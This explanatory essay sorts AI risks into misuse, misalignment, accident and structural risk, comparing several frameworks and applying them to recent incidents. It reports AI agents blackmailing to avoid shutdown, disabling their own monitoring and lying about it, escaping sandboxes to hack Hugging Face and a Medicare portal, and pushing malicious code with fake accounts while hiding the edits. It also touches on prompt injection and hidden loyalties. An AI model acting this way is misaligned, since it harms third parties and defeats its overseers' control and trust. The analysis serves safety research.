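# What counts as AI misuse, how it differs from misalignment, and where threats to democracy fit

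## The basic terms: misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by where the harm comes from. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write messages that trick people into sending money, it is usually called misuse. When an AI agent switches off a safety check and then lies to its developer about it, it is usually called misalignment. (An agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as running programs or sending messages.) When a faulty control system at an electricity company misreads its sensors and cuts off a city's power, it is usually called an accident. Some writers add structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors and that changing one actor or system would not have prevented.

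How people classify a problem affects the solution they favor. Someone who sees misuse will want to control who gets access to an AI system, while someone who sees misalignment will want the developer (the company or body that trains the model and sets its rules) to change the system itself. The categories may also affect which dangers get attention. Election interference and seizures of power appear on some lists of severe AI risk but not others.

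### Misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The word "intentional" excludes accidents and incompetence. For example, a doctor who trusts a wrong dosage from a chatbot has not misused AI in this sense.

"Harmful" is a more difficult term because, as Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge, it is value-laden, which makes misuse a contentious and political concept. They therefore focus on cases that large parts of society would see as harmful, such as automated fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Their list still includes a disputed case, the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition and predictive policing in its persecution of the Uyghurs. A UN report said the persecution might constitute crimes against humanity, but the officials who run the surveillance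 system presumably regard it as law enforcement.

The definition is quoted from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, companies and advocacy groups. The original specifies that the outcomes are harmful "from the victim's point of view", a qualifier that Anderljung and Hazell left out. The qualifier establishes who judges the harm, but taken literally it would make police use of AI to track a terrorist harmful, because the terrorist is worse off from his own point of view. Brundage and colleagues recognised this difficulty, observing that the same surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and that legitimate and illegitimate uses sometimes differ only in degree. Without the qualifier, the definition leaves open who judges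 the harm. Other definitions handle this differently, and Google DeepMind's, for example, takes the developer's wishes into account.

### Misalignment and accident

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Simple errors are excluded because AI systems make them all the time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts with a looser definition that includes any departure from what developers or users intended, even a chatbot's mistaken advice to walk to a car wash. It then places cases on a scale, starting with ordinary errors, such as false statements that a model produces by accident. At the other end is a hypothetical model with a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which studies have not shown in any deployed system. The worrying cases so far fall in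 between, where a model hides information, exploits a loophole or does harm because that advances an objective it has been given or has learned.

In one experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model in a simulated firm read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. CSIS stresses that researchers deliberately built such situations as stress tests. Similar conduct has since occurred in ordinary work. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. So even when nobody disputes what an agent did, it can be unclear whether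 the agent was pursuing an aim or had made a mistake.

An accident is harm that neither the people involved nor the AI system was trying to cause. Older documents use the word more broadly. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines accident risks as all harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which covers both the lying agent and the power cut. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) also uses "accidents" when discussing systems that might deceive their operators or copy themselves without permission. This matters when comparing lists of risks from different years, because a list with no entry for misalignment may include it under accidents.

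### What misuse and accident leave out

Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and threats that emerge when non-malicious actors compete, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety. They said these threats were outside their scope, but called them real, important and urgent, and said they needed further study.

A year later, Allan Dafoe, one of the 26 authors, and Remco Zwetsloot wrote that dividing AI risk into misuse and accident had become the prevailing approach. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and away from what put that person or system in a position to do harm.

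Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a crash in early 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but Uber's engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped. But the career and market pressures would have remained, and reducing them takes regulation and legal liability, which apply to every competitor.

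Unlike the Uber case, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example involves no malfunction. Deterrence depends on each state knowing that its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

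Structural risk is better treated as a perspective on any risk than as a fourth category, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, recommends. On this view, the Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. In the discussion under the post, one reader objects even to the word "accident", arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the cars less safe. The discussion also produced a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent, through harm as a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance one should have known about), down to true accident. The engineers look reckless on that scale. The phrase "intentional use" in the definition of misuse covers only the top of the scale, and much of the harm that people do with AI will probably fall in the middle.

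### The two senses of "AI safety"

The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means preventing only misalignment and accidents, while in the broad sense it means preventing any severe harm from AI, including misuse. Brundage and colleagues used the narrow sense in 2018, when they contrasted the safety literature, which dealt with unintended harm, with their own subject. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines safety narrowly, as the avoidance of "unintended harmful outcomes", but acknowledges that influential documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* often use the word in the broad sense.

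Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a still broader definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whether or not the harms are catastrophic. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but that in practice the field uses a narrower one and often treats work on misinformation, distortions of the democratic process and private concentrations of power as marginal. They infer this from how researchers and organisations talk and act, so it doesn't show why any particular organisation left democracy off a list. They defend the broad definition on the grounds that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who collaborates with whom, and which experts get a hearing in public debate. Under this definition the field would be very large, and would also have to include privacy and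 the economic effects of automation.

The British government faced the same dispute. When it founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned for the institute to test AI systems for capabilities that help malicious users, weak safeguards, signs that people might lose control of them, and "societal impacts", including bias, privacy and effects on democracy. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

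The two remarks are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement published by the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name matched the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. Critics were unconvinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

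The AI Security Institute kept misalignment in its remit alongside misuse, despite the word "security" in its name. Kyle warned in his statement of risks "from the models themselves", and the institute lists alignment and the control of misaligned systems among its areas of research. The disagreement was over which harms deserved the institute's attention and had little to do with the line between misuse and misalignment. Democracy's place in the institute's work became less definite. Its examples of its research include the use of AI to influence people's views, but none is headed "democracy".

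### Four questions for sorting a case

The labels overlap and have shifted over time, so it helps to break them into four simpler questions: who intended the harm, who carried it out, whose rules the act broke, and which harms count. The table applies these questions to the three opening cases and to the surveillance of the Uyghurs.

| Case | Who intended harm | Who carried it out | Whose rules it broke | Does the harm count? |
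| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud by chatbot | The criminal | The criminal, with text from the chatbot | The state's, and normally the developer's | Yes, with little dispute |
| Agent that lies to its developer | No person; possibly the agent | The agent | The developer's | Yes, if loss of oversight is a harm in itself |
| Power cut | Nobody | The faulty system | Perhaps nobody's | Yes |
| Surveillance of the Uyghurs | State officials | Officials, with AI tools | Possibly international law; not the ruling state's own | The state and its victims disagree |

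For most of history, the person who intended a harm also had to carry it out. Someone who wanted to defraud somebody, for example, had to write the letter. AI agents can separate intention from execution, because a person can give a short order and leave nearly all the work to an agent, or an agent can do something nobody ordered. Some writers conclude from such cases that we should drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

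The question about rules also has several possible answers. A developer's usage policy tells customers what they may do with its products. States have laws, and most also have a constitution that takes precedence over those laws. An act can comply with one of these and violate another. In the Uyghur case, the government that makes the rules is also doing the harm.

### Subversion of democracy: outsiders and insiders

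Subversion of democracy means using deception, coercion or captured institutions to stop citizens from choosing, removing or restraining those who govern. The literature on AI misuse covered it from early on. Brundage and colleagues divided malicious use into threats to digital, physical and political security. They defined political security to include a society's ability to hold truthful and free discussions and to carry out just policies legitimately. They thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states but expected democracies to be harmed too.

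The scenarios in Brundage and colleagues' report involve two kinds of people. In some, outsiders deceive voters by circulating a fake video of a politician or sending personalised disinformation to people in swing districts. In others, the threat comes from people who already hold power. For example, police detain a man because a prediction system flagged him after he wrote angry posts and bought smoke bombs for a protest. In another case, media platforms promote some content and bury the rest to steer public opinion, and the report points out that in a democracy, corporations control the tools for doing this. These office-holders and company leaders are insiders, and they are dangerous because they can use AI to escape the courts, elections, regulators or colleagues that would otherwise restrain them.

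The usual defences against misuse work much better against outsiders than against people who run AI companies or governments. Anderljung and Hazell discuss identity checks on customers, filters on what a model will produce, limits on access to computing power, and punishment. Each of these needs an enforcer whom the misuser does not control. A foreign propagandist faces several, including the developer, the social media platform and the police. The head of an AI company may be able to rewrite the usage policy or have the filter removed, and a head of government may be able to change the law. These leaders differ from outsiders more in their position than in their methods. For example, a president who floods the country with fake videos is using an outsider's method, but can also tell the police not to investigate.

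## Google DeepMind's definition, and how other classifications compare

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines misuse partly by what the developer wants, so the definition is hard to apply when the developer approves of the harm or causes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition as part of the laboratory's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

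The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold open. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. For anything in between, they think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide what counts as severe.

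### The four areas

Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse happens when a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer". The user can do this by asking the system for something, modifying it or deploying it. Their example is a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure.

Like misuse, misalignment goes against the developer's intent, but the AI system is responsible for the harm. It "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that satisfy the people checking them.

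The word "knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers any harm that has "intrinsic reasons", which are factors in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. A loan system that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned. So is a trading system that earned rewards for insider trading during training, received penalties only when caught, and came to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

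A mistake is a short series of outputs that directly causes harm, where the system did not know the harm would follow and the developer did not intend it. For example, an agent running a power grid may overload a transmission line and cause a power cut because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Mistakes arise from the system's surroundings. A chatbot also makes a mistake if it jokes about death to someone at a funeral when nobody has told it about the funeral.

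This test helps classify the behaviour of the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. Even if the agent was just too persistent, the persistence came from the agent or its training, so the behaviour would still be misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition. The drawback is that "misalignment" then covers systems with nothing resembling bad intent, such as the loan system.

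Shah and colleagues follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risks (Dafoe also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper), and specify that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Their definition of a mistake specifies a short series of outputs to exclude structural harms, which build up over a long time.

### Why the areas follow bad intent

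Shah and colleagues ask which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the answer determines which protections will work. If a person is malicious, the developer tries to block their access to dangerous capabilities. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit some functions to vetted customers, and stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

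Blocking access does not help against a misaligned system, which is already inside the company. The developer instead tries to improve the model's training feedback, using other AI systems to point out flaws that human checkers would miss. As a second line of defence, the developer treats the model as an "untrusted insider", restricting what it can reach and watching what it does.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, discussed loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as a single risk. Shah and colleagues divide it among three areas. It is misuse if a person deliberately sets a system loose, misalignment if the system escapes oversight by itself, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in charge. Shah and colleagues expect defences against someone who sets a system loose to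 resemble defences against a terrorist who uses AI to build weapons more than defences against a system that escapes by itself.

Since the areas are groups of protections, a single event can belong to more than one. Shah and colleagues call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory. They would start with the protections for both misuse and misalignment, and leave for later work whether such combinations need additional protections.

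The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily bring about. People may also have to settle politically what would count as a solution. Shah and colleagues still call these problems serious, and they think better alignment methods would help governments hold models to standards that are hard to state precisely.

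### Six test cases

The first case is a novice who wants to kill someone and asks a chatbot how to make a poison. This is clearly misuse, because the novice means harm and the developer forbids such requests. But if the model answers despite its training, there is arguably some misalignment too, under the broad sense of "knowingly", because the failure to refuse comes from the model.

In the second case, an outsider hides an instruction in a web page. A company's purchasing agent reads the page and sends the outsider money. The company is both the agent's user, in the ordinary sense, and the victim. Shah and colleagues usually write of a "user" who causes harm, but they also describe misuse as a human deliberately using the system to cause harm. They liken their definition to Brundage and colleagues' idea of malicious use, which includes compromising an AI system. On that reading, the outsider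 has misused the agent. The agent may also have made a mistake, if it had no way of telling whose instruction it was reading. Vetting customers would not prevent this, because the customer is innocent.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a milder, real case. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees who asked for steep discounts got them. When a later version ran a machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues treat unreliable performance and malicious misuse as separate problems for the law. Both can have the same cause, though, because an agent that customers can easily persuade is also one that a criminal can hijack.

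In the third case, an agent with a sales target bribes an official to approve a purchase. Its user wanted sales and never mentioned bribes. If the agent had the information that the payment was a bribe and that its developer would object, the case is misalignment. If it took the payment for an ordinary licence fee because someone had mislabelled the records, the case is a mistake. If training had led the agent to sincerely believe that bribery is acceptable, the case would still be misalignment, as the trading system example shows. If the user had hinted that bribes were welcome, the case would be closer to misuse. The payment looks the same from outside in all these versions, so an investigator would need to know what the user asked for and what was happening inside the model.

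Suppose someone downloads a model whose weights are freely available, retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to write malicious software. Shah and colleagues include modifying a model in their definition, so this is misuse if the developer objects. But if the developer published the model without caring what anyone does with it, writing the software would not violate the developer's intent and, strictly speaking, would not be misuse. It is also unclear who the developer is after the retraining. The person who removed the refusals has arguably become the developer of a new model and is using it as intended.

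In the fifth case, a minister's department has bought an AI system to analyse government records. The contract allows any lawful security purpose, and the department's lawyers have approved the minister's request. The minister tells the system to list people likely to organise opposition to the government. If the developer agreed to such uses, the case falls outside all four areas. It is not misuse, because nothing happened against the developer's intent. It is not misalignment or a mistake, because the system worked as intended. It is not a structural risk either, because one person is at fault and changing that person's behaviour would have prevented the harm. If the contract had ruled out political surveillance, producing the same list would have been misuse.

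In the last case, the head of an AI laboratory trains a secret loyalty into a model, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Whether this is misuse or misalignment depends on who counts as the developer. If the head's wishes count as the developer's, there is no misuse, because nobody can act against their own wishes, and no misalignment, because the model does what its developer intended. If "the developer" means the whole company, including its board, staff and published rules, then the head has misused the model by modifying it, and the modified model is also misaligned. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority. That would hinder a rogue engineer, but it would stop the head only if someone else controlled the limits.

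### What a purely intent-based definition would change

One way to include the minister and the head of the laboratory is to remove the condition about the developer. Anderljung and Hazell's definition has no such condition. Both would then count as misusers even if the contract or the company rules allowed what they did, and so would the person who downloaded the model, even if its licence permitted the use.

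But without the condition, it is again unclear who judges the harm, because the minister will say that the people on the list are dangerous extremists. A rule set by the developer is easier to check. It also suits a plan written for a developer, because a developer can enforce its own rules but has little power over a government's.

Calling the minister a misuser would not provide any protection, either, because refusals and monitoring do not stop a customer whose purpose the developer has accepted. A court, an independent auditor, or officials who can refuse might stop the minister. Shah and colleagues group risks by the protections required against them, and by that standard, wrongdoers who have the developer's permission or control the developer should have their own area.

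### Two classifications without the developer's wishes

Other classifications avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on what the developer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers cases "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". Malfunctions are cases where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Like Shah and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues say that their categories overlap and do not cover everything.

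The minister and the head of the laboratory both fit under malicious use, if one accepts that they are causing harm. The bribing agent counts as a malfunction whether or not it knew what it was doing, because this category includes both unreliable systems and loss of control. Such a broad category makes cases easier to sort but is less useful for deciding what to do, since testing may catch an agent that misreads a record but miss one that hides its behaviour from testers.

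Bengio and colleagues also classify some cases differently from Shah and colleagues. Their section on loss of control, which falls under malfunctions, discusses people who direct an AI system to undermine human control. Google DeepMind would classify these cases as misuse. Bengio and colleagues allow misalignment to mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A secretly loyal model could therefore be misaligned with society while obeying its developer perfectly.

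The MIT AI Risk Repository differs from other classifications because it sorts risks that other people have already listed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in *The AI risk repository*. They wanted a common reference because researchers, governments and companies define the same terms differently and have several names for the same problem.

The repository sorts each risk in two ways, by cause and by subject. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each of the three also has an "other" option for unclear cases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an "intentional" risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". This is broader than bad intent, since it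 seems to include harm that a company foresaw as a side effect and accepted.

For both the novice and the minister, the answers to these questions are that a human caused the harm, intentionally, after deployment. For the bribing agent, the cause changes to an AI system. The head of the laboratory differs from the minister only in timing, because the head acted before the model was deployed. This difference gives investigators a reason to examine the model's training as well as users' requests. But the loyalty causes harm later, through the model's own actions, so someone coding the case could reasonably record it twice.

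The certification company AI CERTs reports that about 65% of the risks in the database arise after deployment and 10% before it, and that intentional and unintentional risks make up about 36% each. These shares may be out of date because the database keeps growing. It had a little over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks as of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The shares also measure how often a kind of risk appears in the frameworks, which may have little to do with how often the harm occurs.

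### Where harm to democracy falls

None of these classifications has a main category for harm to democracy. The table shows where each one puts three things that could cause it.

| | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Repository, by subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence campaigns | Misuse; the wider strain of misinformation on democracy is structural | Malicious use | Malicious actors; the loss of a shared reality is under misinformation |
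| Surveillance | Structural risks | No section of its own | Malicious actors |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned under misuse; lasting dictatorship is structural | No section of its own; hidden control of models is under cyberattacks | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |

How Shah and colleagues classify a danger determines whether their plan addresses it. They count political persuasion by bad actors as misuse, which the plan covers, and warn that it could destabilise democracies. Surveillance that helps make a dictatorship permanent is a structural risk, which the plan does not cover, and they add that their structural examples may or may not amount to severe harm. The plan therefore does more to address foreign propaganda than a government's use of AI against its own citizens.

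Dictatorship is also an awkward example of a structural risk, since Shah and colleagues describe structural harms as harms that no human or AI system intends, and a dictator normally intends to stay in power. The label fits better if we focus on the many people and institutions that failed to stop the dictator over the years.

In their discussion of misuse, Shah and colleagues do recognise that AI may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, because automation means a bad actor needs less help from other people. They also credit law, the police and the intelligence services with preventing most deliberate severe harm so far, but a government may control these institutions.

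Concentration of power is difficult to classify because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, AI can shift power among people and institutions even when it behaves as its operators intend. The paper also cautions that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. This is a fair demand, and it also applies to the minister's list, which does much less damage in a country where judges can order it destroyed and voters can remove the government.

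Bengio and colleagues have no section on surveillance or concentration of power, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the report reviews wider impacts on "concentration of power". They say they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, and wanted to complement broader assessments such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel. They list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the 2025 edition covered and the 2026 edition does not. They may have dropped surveillance along with privacy, but this is an inference.

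The MIT repository comes closest to having a category for attacks on democracy. Its section on malicious actors has a subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, with the aim of manipulating political processes. The subdomain covers both propagandists and government ministers. The repository puts concentration of power in another domain, alongside job quality and energy use. The definition of this risk stresses the unfair distribution of benefits and does not cover whether citizens can still remove those who govern them. Some other lists separate influence from misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, lists "Information Integrity Risks" next to "Misuse and Criminal Risks".

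These choices can mislead people who rely on the headings. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used a statistical topic model to help sort 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk into the repository's domains. The peaks in the "misinformation" category came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Someone relying on the category's name would have thought the newspaper was reporting a surge in misinformation.

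A list of misuse risks will probably omit some threats to democracy. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a survey that asked experts on European AI governance which risks to democratic societies especially concerned them. They most often named concentration of power (55%), followed by disinformation (46%), algorithmic discrimination (41%) and economic disruption (32%). In Shah and colleagues' scheme, disinformation campaigns are misuse, a discriminating algorithm can be misaligned, and growing inequality is structural. Someone who looked only under misuse would find disinformation but could easily miss concentration of power.

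## Network intrusions by AI agents, with and without a human attacker

Shah and colleagues' definitions depend on who meant to cause harm, but the victim of a computer intrusion often cannot tell who did. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. It concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intruder carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

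Eight months earlier, Anthropic had described a series of intrusions that also ran faster than any human team could work, peaking at several operations a second. In that case, people had chosen the targets and wanted the data. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that the two kinds of case look identical, and in the victim's server logs they nearly do. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what instructions the agent had, what it had reason to believe, and what the people running it should have foreseen.

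### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

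Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators did the rest, mostly at a few decision points. They picked the targets, approved the move from surveying to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

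These figures come from Anthropic alone, which can see only how people use its own models. They also measure labour, which is a poor guide to responsibility. For example, an officer who selects a target and orders an artillery strike is responsible for it, despite doing very little of the physical work.

The campaign is misuse under all the definitions discussed so far. The operators intended the harm, and without them there would have been no attack. They also acted against the developer's wishes, which meets Google DeepMind's extra condition. They broke Anthropic's rules and presumably the laws of the countries they targeted, though they probably did not act against the wishes of the state that sponsored them.

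Claude's own responsibility is less clear. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators lied about who they were and said the work was defensive. That deception partly excuses Claude. But Claude also ranked stolen records by intelligence value, which is hard to reconcile with a defensive test, and an agent that paid more attention to what it was doing might have stopped. There is arguably some misalignment here too, as in the case of the would-be poisoner.

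Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it would be unwise to count on the obstacle lasting.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion began as an internal OpenAI test that asks a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure the most they could do. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they obtained it, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

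A month later, OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the agents' conduct as misaligned and said that "no human directed" it. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had tested alongside it, played a smaller part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

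Most of the agents gained nothing by this. They had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's version of the test would also check how they had found them. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days.

The agents that carried on attacking Hugging Face fit Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment quite well, because the agents' written reasoning shows they had the information they needed to see that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to, as if that agent could give permission. A few withdrew, and one of those called the attack "clearly unethical". A sceptic could object that OpenAI asked its models to hack, removed the safeguards and got hacking, which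 sounds more like a careless experiment than a misaligned AI, but the agents' reasoning is the best evidence against this.

The sceptic is right that OpenAI was careless. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble but had not switched it on for these tests, much as the brake had been disabled in the Uber crash. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up.

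Outsiders have checked the agents' behaviour more thoroughly than OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the breach but not late May, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

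### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agent opened restricted files as well as public ones. OpenAI said the agent had reached only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records.

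The label depends first on what the user asked the agent to do. If the user wanted the restricted files, this is misuse, however little data the agent obtained. If the user asked only for some health statistics, the agent itself chose how to get them, and the case is either misalignment or a mistake. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed access controls, which is evidence against a mistake. An agent can accidentally find a private file left in a public folder, but an access control is a sign that the owner does not want the agent there.

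Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, ordered a forensic investigation and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Part of his complaint was that OpenAI told the government about the breach too late, on 10 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The delay was a human failure, whether OpenAI's staff had known for weeks or had failed to notice the breach, and better alignment of the agent would not have prevented it.

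### The AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The attack failed because a human reviewer refused the code.

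AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

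Unlike OpenAI's agents, Mythos 5 could reach its targets without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given the agent internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both steps were common practice in such tests. AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed.

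According to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Anthropic judged that its model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, and it did not blame the test.

### Did Mythos 5 think the maintainer was real?

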